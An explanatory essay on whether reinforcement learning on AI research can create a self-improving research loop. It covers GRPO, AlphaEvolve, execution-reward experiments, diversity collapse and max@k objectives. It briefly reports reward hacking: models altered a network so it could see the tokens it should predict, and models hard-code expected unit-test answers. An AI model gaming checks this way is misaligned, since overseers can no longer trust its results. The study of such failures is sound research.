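# Can reinforcement learning on AI research produce a self-improving research loop?

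## Background: how a model is trained by reward, and what AI research consists of

A research loop is a cycle in which an AI trained to do research improves the training of its successor, which developers then train to do research in the same way. The idea goes back at least to 1964, when the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that the first machine more intelligent than a person would set off an "intelligence explosion". *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop on the subject at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The experts there disagreed about whether growing use of AI in AI research would speed up progress or whether the effect would level off.

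Reinforcement learning (RL) is a training method that makes a model's higher-scoring outputs more likely and its lower-scoring outputs less likely. If a computer can score AI research, RL can perhaps train a model to do that research better, and the improved model can help build the next one. This is one version of a self-improving research loop.

### Policy, rollout and reward

A large language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine those probabilities, and training changes them. Developers first train the model to predict text from the web, then usually fine-tune it on human-written demonstrations. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng et al., 2025) notes that good demonstrations are hard to obtain in sufficient number.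 Reinforcement learning (RL) can train a model without demonstrations if there is a way to tell good answers from bad ones.

The policy is the model being trained, viewed as a rule for choosing its next output in a given situation. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, and the reward is a number that scores the attempt. In the simplest case, the rollout is a single reply, such as an answer to a mathematics problem. Zhang and colleagues use the term "agentic RL" for longer rollouts, in which the model takes an action such as running code, receives the output, and acts again. The reward may then come in stages for partial progress, or only at the end. Research involves these longer rollouts, because a model may have to read a training script, edit it, start a run and wait for the result before it receives any reward.

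A verifiable reward is a score that an automatic check computes without human judgment. For mathematics problems with known answers, the usual reward is 1 if the model's answer is equivalent to the correct one and 0 otherwise (*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, 2026). For code, the reward can come from unit tests, which check that a program returns the right outputs. For a machine-learning experiment, it can come from a measured loss, which is the size of the prediction error after training. Where no such check exists, developers often train a second network, called a reward model, to imitate human judgments of quality.

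### How GRPO turns rewards into training

REINFORCE, one of the oldest RL algorithms for this purpose, raises the probability of outputs that led to high reward and lowers the probability of outputs that led to low reward. It works much better with a baseline, because whether a reward of 0.6 is good depends on whether the model usually gets 0.2 or 0.9 on that task. A widely used successor, proximal policy optimization, trains a separate network to predict the baseline. That network is typically about as large as the model being trained, so the method needs a lot of memory and compute.

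*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy makes several attempts at the same task, and the average reward of the group serves as the baseline. Each attempt then receives an advantage, a number that sets the direction and strength of the training signal:

A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

Here R_i is the reward of attempt i, and mean(R) and std(R) are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards.

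Suppose a model attempts a task four times, failing three times and succeeding once, for rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1. The mean reward is 0.25, so each failure is 0.25 below the mean and the success is 0.75 above it. The squares of these deviations average 0.1875, and the square root of that average, 0.433, is the standard deviation. Dividing each deviation by the standard deviation gives an advantage of about −0.58 for each failure and +1.73 for the success. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by three instead of four, gives −0.5 and +1.5.) Training then makes every token of the successful attempt somewhat more probable and every token of the failed attempts somewhat less probable. The full algorithm also limits how much one update can shift the policy and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model.

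DeepSeek used this method to raise its model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition-level problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. The rewards came from a learned reward model, so the result is evidence for the algorithm but not for verifiable rewards.

If all the attempts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, so a research problem far beyond the model's ability is as useless for training as a trivial one. A rare success gets a large advantage. DeepSeek sampled 64 attempts per question, and a lone success among 64 would have an advantage of about +7.9. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to tasks on which nearly all attempts fail or nearly all succeed.

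The division also removes the absolute size of the differences between rewards. Rewards of 0.500, 0.500, 0.500 and 0.501 produce the same advantages as 0, 0, 0 and 1. If the reward is a measured loss, a chance difference can therefore change the weights as much as a real discovery. *HarnessTTT* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which applies RL to scientific search problems, leaves the division out for this reason.

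### The steps of AI research, and which of them a computer can score

Toner and colleagues found little data on what AI research consists of in practice. They sort the work by job. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas should get computing time. Research engineers write the code, keep the experiments running, fix bugs and collect data. The table instead follows a single study from start to finish, which is more helpful for seeing where a reward could come from. In this study, a team wants a small language model to predict text better after a fixed amount of training.

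| Step | In the example | Automatic score |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Does the model waste the early part of its training? | None |
| Proposing an experiment | Raise the learning rate (the size of each weight change) sooner | Only indirectly, through the result of the run |
| Implementing it | Edit the training script | Yes: unit tests, and whether the script runs |
| Running it | Train the model and measure its loss on text held back from training | Yes: the loss |
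| Interpreting it | Decide whether the change caused the lower loss or luck did | Partly: repeat runs can expose luck, but not explain a real effect |
| Deciding what to do next | Refine the idea, test it on a larger model, or drop it | Only later, through the results of further experiments |

The parts of research with direct scores are the engineering ones, in the middle of the table. According to Toner and colleagues, current models also help most with these parts, especially coding. The loss strictly measures the training run, but a developer can also use it to reward the proposal that led to the run, and experiments with RL on research rely on this. The reward then depends on both the idea and the code, so a good idea with a bug in its implementation gets the same low reward as a bad idea.

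Choosing a research question is harder to train with reward. A loss can be used to rank two training scripts, but it doesn't measure whether lowering the loss on that text was worthwhile. Someone also has to create the score. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, count identifying problems and creating benchmarks (standard tests with a score) among the main activities of AI research. They observe that major advances have often paired a new method with new data, as when the image collection ImageNet and the neural network AlexNet together changed computer vision. In an RL setup that starts from a finished benchmark, part of the research has already been done for the model.

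### Assistants, searchers and trained researchers

People use "AI doing AI research" and "AI improving itself" to describe several different arrangements. Weston and Foerster's survey of the term "self-improvement" covers everything from ordinary training to a system that completely redesigns itself, which they consider still theoretical. For RL on research, it matters most whether the model's own weights change as a result of the research it does.

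Using a trained model as a research assistant does not change its weights. Toner and colleagues describe heavy use of such assistants inside the leading AI companies, often with models that the public cannot yet use. One researcher at the workshop said that on well-chosen tasks a model could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of an AI company had used internal tools to generate about a thousand RL environments, the simulated tasks on which future models train. Such help can speed up research considerably, though Toner and colleagues also cite a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down.

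A fixed model can also search for better solutions by trial, with no person involved between attempts. The best-known system of this kind is AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe in detail. A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any version of it. The system then repeats a cycle:

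1. It draws earlier programs and their scores from a database and puts them into a prompt.
2. Language models from Google's Gemini family propose edits to one of the programs.
3. The system runs the edited program through the scoring function.
4. It stores the new program with its score, and promising programs go into later prompts.

Novikov and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. The search can also be cheap. In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) used an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve to determine three previously unknown values in graph theory, at an estimated $15 to $30 for each case they tried. They explain that all the discovery happens while the models are in use, with no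 training on the problem.

Autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026, applies the same principle to machine learning. Noqta's *Andrej Karpathy Open-Sources Autoresearch* describes a training script of roughly 630 lines and a file of written instructions. An agent running on an existing model such as Claude or GPT edits the script, trains a small language model for five minutes and measures its loss on text held back from training. If the loss has fallen, the agent keeps the edit; otherwise it reverts the edit and tries something else. VentureBeat reports 126 experiments in one overnight run. The code belongs to the small model, and the run leaves Claude or GPT unchanged, so VentureBeat's description of the agent reading "its own source code" is misleading.

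Both systems improve only a program and a record of past attempts. Ma and colleagues note that in searches of this kind, design knowledge is "re-derived per task rather than accumulated". AlphaEvolve starts each new problem with whatever skill Gemini already had.

RL on AI research trains the same model that does the research. The model proposes or carries out experiments, their results become rewards, and an algorithm such as GRPO uses those rewards to adjust the model's weights so that it does better on later problems, including ones outside its training set. The question of whether RL can produce a self-improving loop concerns only this arrangement.

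The boundary is not sharp. TTT-Discover, the method in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), changes the weights by RL, but only to solve one problem, not to produce a model that is good at others. Ma and colleagues count 25,600 rollouts per problem. Such training may still produce some general skill. *ThetaEvolve* (2025), which adds RL to an AlphaEvolve-style search, reports that the trained models also made faster progress on tasks they had not trained on.

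### Why one improved researcher is not yet a loop

If RL makes a model, A, better at finding efficient training methods, A might find a change that cuts the cost of training by 10%. Its developers could then use that change to train a successor, B. B would not necessarily be better at research than A, since the developers could keep the saving or spend it on making B better at conversation.

Suppose instead that they use it to improve research skill, and that B, after the same RL, finds a further 1%. Its successor C finds nothing useful. A improved B, and B improved C, but the process has stopped. For a loop to form, each model's findings have to go into the next model's training and make it a better researcher, and that model has to find further improvements. Whether the gains then build up or fade depends on the gain ratio, which is the improvement made in one round divided by the improvement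 made in the round before. Here the ratio is 0.1 and then zero.

AlphaEvolve is a real case of the first step, although with a fixed model. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system made a matrix-multiplication routine used in training Gemini 23% faster, which shortened Gemini's total training time by 1%. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool in the design of the company's next AI chips. Novikov and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve performs better when its language model is better, so improvements to the model could in turn improve the system. But a 1% saving allows only about 1% more training, and there is no reason to expect that a model with 1% more training will find another improvement as large. The routine that AlphaEvolve sped up also has less inefficiency left to remove.

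## The proposal and the premises it rests on

In a May 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, Sholto Douglas made the case for training models on AI research. Douglas was then working on scaling up RL at the AI company Anthropic. "ML research is one of the easier things to RL on in some respects," he said, "once you get to a certain level of capability." His reason was that machine learning has a well-defined objective: "Did the loss go down?"

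Patel had asked how much of AI progress takes deep understanding and how much comes from trying many ideas. Douglas mentioned Noam Shazeer, a leading designer of language-model architectures, and said that only about 5% of Shazeer's ideas work, so even the best researchers depend on trial and error. Douglas thought that once a model can implement one of Shazeer's ideas by itself, developers could let models run experiments and build up an intuition for discovery from the results. He expected models to eventually become superhuman in any area of science that offers this kind of feedback.

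Elsewhere in the interview he was more cautious. RL on language models had proved itself conclusively, he thought, only in competitive programming and mathematics.

The "feedback loop" Douglas describes runs inside the training of one model. In his remark about the loss, he does not claim that the resulting researcher would build a better successor, which would build a better one in turn. But according to Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay on AI policy, every leading AI company has a public goal of creating AI agents that build their own next versions. The essay assumes that AI research consists largely of optimizing software, testing experiments and building interfaces, and that much of this is software engineering.

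### Three precedents

Weston and Foerster point out that in the 2010s, training mostly changed a model's weights, while the architecture, the data, the objective, the update rule and the code stayed fixed. One well-known system automated the architecture, another the data, and a third the update rule.

In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) trained a small neural network, the controller, to design the architectures of other networks. The controller wrote out each design as a list of choices, such as the size and number of the filters in each layer. The system built each network, trained it on CIFAR-10 (a standard collection of small images), and measured its accuracy on 5,000 images held back from training. The reward was the cube of the accuracy, which widens the gaps between good designs. For example, accuracies of 90% and 95% become rewards of 0.73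 and 0.86. REINFORCE then made the choices behind the better networks more probable, using a running average of earlier accuracies as the baseline.

After 12,800 designs and some final tuning, the best network had a test error of 3.65%. That was 0.09 percentage points lower than the previous best network of a similar type, although one human-designed network in Zoph and Le's comparison reached 3.46%. In a separate experiment on text, the controller designed a component that outperformed the LSTM, a standard building block of language models at the time. According to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), the search occupied 800 GPUs for two weeks, and later methods reduced the computation by letting candidate networks share weights.

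People chose the images, the layer options and the training procedure for each candidate. They also designed the controller, which was itself an LSTM. To close the loop, they would have had to rebuild the controller with the better component and check whether it then found better designs.

AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, generated its own training data by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that it started from random moves, knowing only the rules, and reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go within 24 hours. The reward was the result of the game. A neural network estimated which moves were promising and which side was winning, and a search procedure used those estimates to look ahead and find better moves than the network's first guesses. Training made the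 network better at predicting the search's choices and the results of the games, which made the next search stronger.

This was a working self-improvement loop, and it depended on an unusually good way to judge the results. The rules of chess determine the winner with certainty, and checking them takes almost no computation. Playing the games took much more, and DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's AI chips for it. The opponent also improved at the same rate as the player, so the games never became hopeless or trivial. Douglas called this setting extremely friendly to RL.

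People still supplied the rules, the network design, the search procedure and the learning algorithm. AlphaZero became better at playing, but no better at designing learning algorithms. Its skill also didn't transfer between games. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that the same general design worked for all three games, but a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

*disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, automated the design of the update rule, the part of an RL algorithm that turns rewards into weight changes. People designed the advantage formula in GRPO, which is part of such a rule. *disco rl* instead used a neural network as the rule, starting with random weights, so the first updates were random. A large population of agents used this shared rule to learn in different simulated environments. The researchers estimated how well the agents performed and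 calculated how to change the rule so that agents would perform better.

They trained one version of the rule on 57 Atari video games, and it also worked on games outside that set. The learned rules matched or beat the leading hand-designed algorithms on several benchmarks. The rules improved with more varied training environments, and they worked for agents much larger than the ones used to discover them. *GREMLIN* (2026), a smaller project that follows the same procedure, puts the experience needed for the best Atari rule at about 34.2 billion steps of play.

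This system comes closest of the three to AI research because it produces a better way to train AI. But people chose the environments, the scores and the procedure for improving the rule, and the agents that benefited from the new rule played games rather than looking for further rules. The procedure also calculated each change to the rule directly, whereas RL on AI research would train a model to propose changes.

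A language model can in principle work on all these parts, since it can propose any change it can write as code. It also starts with extensive knowledge of machine learning. Douglas considers this the main difference from AlphaZero, which had no way to earn its first rewards on real-world tasks. A language model can, at least occasionally, suggest a new training objective that works, which is impossible for a controller limited to a menu of filter sizes. The wider range of proposals makes the judge more important, because there are more ways to raise the score without making a useful discovery.

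### The six premises

The argument that RL on AI research can produce a self-improving loop needs six premises.

1. A computer can score research results. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes RL with scores from real experiments, which raised the average quality of a model's ideas but not the quality of its best ones.
2. The scores arrive cheaply and quickly enough for RL. Zoph and Le needed thousands of them, and even for their small networks a single score could take hours.
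3. There are enough varied research problems to train on. The learned rule of Oh and colleagues improved with the variety of its environments, but those were ready-made games.
4. The score tracks research that matters, so that a model cannot keep raising it without doing better research. Douglas himself observed that models sometimes find the expected answers to unit tests and write them directly into their code.
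5. Skill gained on scored problems carries over to open-ended ones, where the researcher also has to decide what to work on and what counts as success. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, report that AI agents outperformed human researchers on one open problem, which is evidence of skill at that problem but not of transfer to others.
6. Each round's gain makes the next gain at least as large. In other words, the gain ratio is 1 or more.

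If the first three premises hold, RL can raise a model's score on research problems. Suppose developers train a model until it is very good at lowering the loss of a small network in five-minute runs. If premise 4 is false, the model's changes may help in those runs but have no effect, or do harm, in a run that lasts for weeks. If premise 4 is true but premise 5 is false, the changes also help in long runs, but the model is excellent only at tuning training scripts. It would not notice, for example, that the loss had stopped being a good measure of what users need.

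If all five are true, developers have a better AI researcher. That would be valuable even if the process went no further, just as a better chip-design program is valuable without designing its own replacement.

### Why only the sixth premise produces a self-sustaining loop

Premises 1 to 5 concern a single round of training. They allow a second round but do not determine how much it will achieve. Suppose the first trained researcher finds improvements that make its successor 10% better at research. The successor's greater skill should help it find further improvements, but these are harder to find because its predecessor has already found the easiest ones. The gain ratio depends on which effect is larger.

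If the two effects cancel out, the ratio is 1 and every round brings another 10%. After ten rounds, the latest model is about 2.6 times as good at research as the first, and the growth has no built-in limit. If the ratio is 0.5, the gains are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, which compound toward a limit of about 21%. Premises 1 to 5 can be true in both cases.

People who disagree about automated AI research often disagree about premise 6. Hyperdimensional summarizes the pessimistic view with the rule of thumb that raising reliability from 90% to 99% takes about ten times as much computing power, and raising it from 99% to 99.9% takes ten times as much again. Optimists reply that there are still many easy improvements in algorithms. The essay cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that human-led research makes a single company's use of computing power about four times as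 efficient each year. Because that gain comes from research that people direct, with growing budgets, it does not measure how much an AI researcher would gain from its own previous improvement.

Premise 5, however, may be stronger than a loop needs. If finding ways to lower a loss with less compute were enough to make the next model better at the same task, the cycle could continue without any skill at open-ended research, though people would have to supply new questions and benchmarks as the old ones ran out. Such a loop would be narrower than the one advocates usually describe, and it would still need premise 6.

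### The case for keeping people in the loop

Weston and Foerster, who work at Meta's AI research group FAIR, propose "co-improvement", in which developers build AI specifically to do research with people. They think removing people from AI research is the wrong goal. Instead, humans and AI would jointly choose problems, create benchmarks, design experiments and analyze errors, and both would become better at research in the process.

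Their first reason is that a team of people and current AI systems should find important new methods sooner than either would alone, because they are good at different things. Human researchers made past advances through many small steps and dead ends, and anything that makes those researchers more effective shortens the search.

They also consider collaboration safer, because a fully autonomous system can pursue a badly specified goal. The goal of "solving AI", for instance, does not by itself include what people need from AI. If people take part in every round, they can see what is changing and redirect the work before the next round begins. Weston and Foerster do not oppose very capable AI. They expect successful co-improvement to end in a system that can improve itself, but they are concerned with how much influence people have along the way.

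Co-improvement would still involve training models for research. Weston and Foerster note that AI became much better at coding after developers concentrated on it, and they want developers to put the same effort into collaboration, with new benchmarks and training data. The approach depends less on some of the six premises, since people can choose the questions and judge the results that no program can score. Premise 5 in particular matters less if a person handles the open-ended part.

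The safety argument is stronger than the speed argument. Weston and Foerster's position paper includes no experiment comparing a mixed team with an autonomous system. They also expect AI to outpace people in more and more skills, which would gradually remove the mixed team's advantage. Human attention is also limited. Wen and colleagues describe a shortage of human researchers as the main obstacle to progress on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as intended. Trenton Bricken, Douglas's colleague at Anthropic, suggested in the same interview that once agents produce results easily, the bottleneck may be whether a person can check them.

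Douglas also described a possibility close to co-improvement. If models never acquire Shazeer's intuition but can carry out his ideas, they might still let him work 100 times faster. Patel pointed out that Shazeer does not have enough computing power to try all his ideas anyway.

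## Rewarding the measured result of an experiment

The most direct way for a computer to score a research idea is to run the experiment and measure the result. That result can then serve as a reward, called an execution reward. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Chenglei Si, Zitong Yang and colleagues at Stanford University used this kind of reward to train a proposer, a model that decides which idea to try next, on two problems in language-model training.

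### From an idea to a score

The proposer wrote each idea in plain language, and an automated system with three parts tested it.

1. The implementer, a language model with access to the original code, wrote ten versions of the necessary edit in parallel. If an edit did not fit the code, the model saw the error and could revise its work twice. The first edit that fit went on to the next step.
2. The scheduler collected the edited code, checked what hardware it needed and prepared the job.
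3. The worker ran the experiment on a cluster of GPUs and returned the measurements.

The pre-training task came from the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model (124 million weights) to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. For RL, Si and colleagues fixed the training time at 25 minutes and used 1 divided by the loss as the reward. In the post-training task, the proposer had to improve the way GRPO trains a 1.5-billion-weight model on mathematics problems. The reward was the model's best accuracy on a separate set of problems, which was 48.0% with the unmodified code. The researchers also trained the proposer with GRPO, so its task was to improve the method used to train it.

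In both tasks, the proposer could suggest any change, from a new learning rate to a new architecture. This freedom also let models cheat. Several times during early development, they changed the small network so that it had access to the tokens it was supposed to predict. The researchers then changed the final test to reveal one token at a time and put the evaluation code out of the models' reach.

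Automatic scoring worked well enough to train on. When Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Opus implemented their own pre-training ideas, more than 90% of the ideas ran. But a reward based on execution depends heavily on which model writes the code, as well as on the idea. On the post-training task, 84% of Sonnet's ideas ran when Sonnet also wrote the code, but only 42% ran when OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote it.

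### A higher average, but no better best idea

Qwen3-30B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, proposed the ideas. In each epoch of training, it wrote one group of 256 ideas for post-training or 128 for pre-training. Testing a whole group at once took 256 GPUs for post-training and 1,024 for pre-training. Any idea that failed to run earned a reward of zero.

On the post-training task, the average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 epochs. On the pre-training task, it rose from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 epochs. The reward of the best idea in each epoch fluctuated without a clear upward trend on either task.

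Even the higher averages, which include zeros for failed ideas, are below what the unmodified code would score (0.480 on post-training and about 0.307 on pre-training). If every post-training idea that ran only matched the unmodified code, increasing the share of ideas that ran from 53% to 71% would raise the average from 0.253 to 0.343. On pre-training, an increase from 63% to 80% would be enough to account for the rise. The proposer may therefore have learned mainly to avoid crashes. Si and colleagues also report the pre-training result as a fall in average loss from 5.150 to 4.066, but they calculate these figures by taking the reciprocal of an average that includes the zeros, so neither figure describes a typical working run.

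### Why the proposer settled on two ideas

In the first epoch of the pre-training task, 51 of the 128 ideas were versions of two simple changes, and by the last epoch 119 were. One change replaces RMSNorm with LayerNorm, a similar way of keeping the numbers inside a network at a steady scale. The other evaluates the network using a running average of its recent weights instead of its latest weights. Researchers call it diversity collapse when a model's proposals narrow during RL to a few that reliably score.

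The rewards made these safe choices attractive. The unmodified pre-training code reaches a loss of 3.255 and earns about 0.307. The lowest loss found in the study, 3.1407, would earn about 0.318. A major improvement therefore earns only 0.011 more than a change with no effect, while a crash earns 0.307 less. An ambitious idea that either matches the study's best result or crashes has to run more than 96% of the time to earn a higher average reward than a harmless edit.

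GRPO's advantage formula does little to correct this. In a group of 100 ideas, 29 might crash, 70 might match the unmodified code and one might match the study's best result. The crashes would get an advantage of about −1.56, the 70 ordinary ideas +0.64 each and the best idea +0.72, so training would encourage the best idea only slightly more than a change that achieved nothing. If the other 99 ideas had all matched the unmodified code, the best idea's advantage would have been almost +10, because the formula divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which would have been tiny. But by the time crashes become rare, a proposer that has learned to propose safe changes produces few unusual ideas to reward.

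The proposer, Qwen3-30B, writes out its reasoning before it states an idea. This reasoning also shrank quickly during training, while the ideas themselves stayed about the same length. In earlier RL on mathematics and code, such reasoning tended to grow. Si and colleagues compared the 30% of ideas with the longest reasoning to the 30% with the shortest over the first 20 epochs, and found that the ideas with long reasoning consistently ran less often. They suggest that longer reasoning leads to more complicated ideas, which the implementer is more likely to get wrong, so the proposer learns to reason more briefly. If they are right, a more capable implementer would partly correct this, because fewer complicated ideas would earn zero due to bugs.

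They briefly tried three remedies on the post-training task:

- They added ideas and results from the previous epoch to the prompt, which brought no significant improvement.
- They paid a bonus for longer outputs. The reasoning stopped shrinking, but the total reward did not go up.
- They subtracted a penalty when an idea shared many words with ideas from the previous epoch. The ideas stayed varied and the reward rose, but not markedly more than in the main run.

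The researchers stopped all three runs early, so the runs say little about what longer training or better versions of the remedies would achieve.

### Better ideas from fixed models

Si and colleagues also used this scoring system for an evolutionary search similar to AlphaEvolve, with fixed models. The first round consisted of new ideas. Later rounds mixed variants that combined earlier successes with ideas that had to differ from earlier ones. Variants initially made up half of this mix, and their share grew as the search continued.

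On post-training, Claude 4.5 Sonnet reached 69.4% in the third round, against the 48.0% baseline. It found that a simpler update rule, without GRPO's limit on how far one update can shift the policy, worked better in this setup, and then it tuned the settings. The best student working on the same task in a Stanford course reached 68.8%. On pre-training, Claude 4.5 Opus cut the time to reach the target loss from 35.9 minutes to 19.7. The best human entry in the public contest was still much faster, at less than 2.1 minutes.

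The search tested 500 ideas per model on post-training and 800 on pre-training, far fewer than the roughly 10,000 and 8,700 tested in the RL runs. Using the results of earlier rounds helped, since the search with GPT-5 beat the best of an equal number of independent ideas. The search's results kept improving over the ten rounds with Opus but levelled off early with Sonnet and GPT-5.

The search used much stronger models than Qwen3-30B, so this is not a fair comparison of search and RL. But the search results show that both tasks had plenty of room for better ideas, so a lack of better ideas to find cannot explain why the maximum stayed flat under RL.

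### Average against maximum

RL normally maximizes the average reward, which is the right goal when people will use every output. But a research team can throw away 99 failed experiments and keep the one that worked.

Suppose policy A improves a training script by 1 unit every time, while policy B improves it by 10 units in 5% of tries and otherwise achieves nothing. B's average improvement is 0.5 units, half of A's. But if a team runs 100 experiments from each policy, the best result from A will be 1 unit, while B has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95^100) of producing at least one 10-unit improvement.

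Standard GRPO favors A. Suppose a model uses both strategies, and a group contains four attempts of each. There is an 81% chance that no B attempt succeeds, in which case each A attempt gets an advantage of +1 and each B attempt gets −1, for a B total of −4. There is a 17% chance that exactly one B attempt succeeds. That attempt gets about +2.6 and the three failed B attempts get about −0.6 each, so the B total is only about +1. Over many groups, the model learns to choose A. Dividing by the standard deviation strengthens this effect, because a reward of 10 increases the standard deviation, which reduces the advantage of the attempt that earned it.

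Maximizing the average can still make sense when experiments are expensive and the team can run only a few. With one or two tries, A has the higher expected best result, but B does from the third try on. The team also has to recognize the best result, which is harder when measurements are noisy because the top score may be due to luck.

### Training for the best attempt

Developers can change the RL objective to max@k, the expected best reward among k attempts. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a growing body of work in which models trained on the reward of single attempts do worse than they could on the best of k. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) describes a version for GRPO that converts a group's rewards into advantages for this objective. Roughly, an attempt gets credit for raising the best result in its set. Policy B's rare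 10 then gets a lot of credit, and one more 1 from policy A gets almost none. Si and colleagues trained on the reward of single attempts, so their flat maximum is not evidence against training on max@k.

TTT-Discover, the method in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, provides the clearest evidence that such a change can work. It trains on one problem at a time and needs only a single good solution, so in place of the average reward, it maximizes

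J = log E[e^(βR)]

Here R is the reward, E is the average over attempts, and β sets how much extra weight the highest rewards get. J ranks policies by their average reward when β is close to zero and by their highest reward when β is very large. In the example above, β = 1 gives policy A a value of 1 and policy B a value of about 7.0, and B scores higher whenever β exceeds about 0.14. A large β makes early training unstable, and a small β leaves almost no signal later, when improvements are tiny, so the method adjusts β during training.

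TTT-Discover also stores earlier solutions and starts new attempts from them, so a complicated solution can develop over many attempts. It ranks these solutions by the best result each has led to so far, with a bonus for those it has rarely used as starting points.

The researchers used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, at a cost of about $500 per problem. They compared the result with the best of 25,600 attempts by the same model without training, the same number of attempts that TTT-Discover made. In a past contest to write a fast GPU program for an operation in the protein-folding system AlphaFold, TTT-Discover's program ran in 1,161 microseconds on one type of GPU, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry and 5,390 for the best untrained attempt. The method also set new records on two open mathematics problems, and its programs would have won two past programming contests.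 But it fell short of AlphaEvolve's record on a third mathematics problem, and in a second GPU contest it was no faster than the best human entries.

The researchers tested which parts of the method mattered by removing each in turn on the first GPU problem. The times come from their own tests, so they differ slightly from the contest's official figures.

| Training objective | Starts from earlier solutions? | Best running time (microseconds) |
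|---|---|---|
| Favors the best attempts | Yes | 1,203 |
| Average reward | Yes | 1,986 |
| No training | Yes | 2,061 |
| Favors the best attempts | No | 5,274 |
| Average reward | No | 5,329 |
| No training | No | 5,352 |

When the model could build on earlier solutions, training on the average reward made the best program only 4% faster than it was without training, while training for the best attempts made it 42% faster. Without earlier solutions, the choice of objective made little difference. In the main RL runs of Si and colleagues, the proposer always started from the same original code, as in the second-to-last row, so a new objective alone might not have been enough to fix them.

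*Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) also applied ordinary GRPO to single GPU-programming problems. Performance peaked after one or two updates and then declined, but the experiment used only 320 attempts, far fewer than TTT-Discover used.

TTT-Discover's focus on one problem at a time is an important limitation for a research loop. A faster GPU program could make a successor cheaper to train, as AlphaEvolve's did for Gemini, but the successor would not gain any research skill from the process. The method also needs a reward that rises gradually with the quality of the solution, and the paper leaves problems with rare or all-or-nothing rewards for later work.

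### Rewarding variety

Another response to diversity collapse is to reward the proposer for different ideas, but it is hard to decide what counts as different. Si and colleagues tried a penalty that compared words, but a model can describe the same method in many ways.

Zou, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *REI* that this happens in practice. They trained a proposer for recommender systems, the programs that choose which products to show a customer, and had a language model sort its ideas into families of methods. During GRPO training, measures of variety in wording changed by 2% to 8%, while measures of variety in methods changed by 18% to 29%. The wording still looked varied, but more and more of the ideas belonged to the same family.

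Their rewards came from a model that predicts whether an idea will work, so this was not RL on measured results. Using a predictor let them vary the accuracy of the reward. The least accurate of three predictors ranked pairs of ideas correctly 55% of the time, and the most accurate 83%. With the better predictor, the share of the most common family rose from 49.1% to 62.5%. More accurate scores made the collapse worse, probably because they favored the leading family more consistently. If the same is true of execution rewards, better measurement alone will not prevent diversity collapse.

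Zou and colleagues propose a correction that estimates how well each family of ideas usually scores and adjusts the rewards to offset the difference, so an idea from a high-scoring family has to beat others in that family. The best idea from each family in a group keeps its full reward. In tests on a real recommender system, a coding agent implemented the ideas and trained the resulting models. The success rate for a single idea barely changed, from 0.68 to 0.69, while the success rate with three ideas rose from 0.79 to 0.83. More variety should produce this pattern, since three different ideas are less likely to fail together. The gain is small, though, and a success rate does not measure how much the best idea improved the system.

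Other papers reward variety from the start. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) adds a bonus for less common kinds of mechanism, and *CURIO* (2026) steers exploration toward outcomes that a second model fails to predict.

### An independent test on the autoresearch task

Karpathy's autoresearch task uses five-minute training runs, which take little enough compute that small teams can try RL on it. Naihin and Fallah (2026) did so with Qwen3-14B in *RL Training for LLM Agents on Live Task Improvement Loops*. Their independent report has not been peer reviewed and compares runs with very different numbers of attempts, but it includes results that don't favor RL.

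They used two algorithms, GRPO and self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO). SDPO gives a copy of the model feedback on an attempt and trains the original to imitate what the copy would have written. The model can therefore learn from a failed attempt even if every other attempt failed too. The table shows the validation loss in bits per byte, where lower is better. The unmodified script scored 1.056.

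| Proposer (all Qwen3-14B) | Attempts | Best loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no feedback | 50 | 1.032 | 1.122 |
| Untrained, earlier results in the prompt | 50 | 1.038 | 1.066 |
| During GRPO training | 4,864 | 1.037 | Not reported |
| During SDPO training | 7,920 | 1.023 | Not reported |
| After SDPO, no feedback | 50 | 1.028 | 1.060 |
| After SDPO, earlier results in the prompt | 50 | 1.023 | 1.071 |

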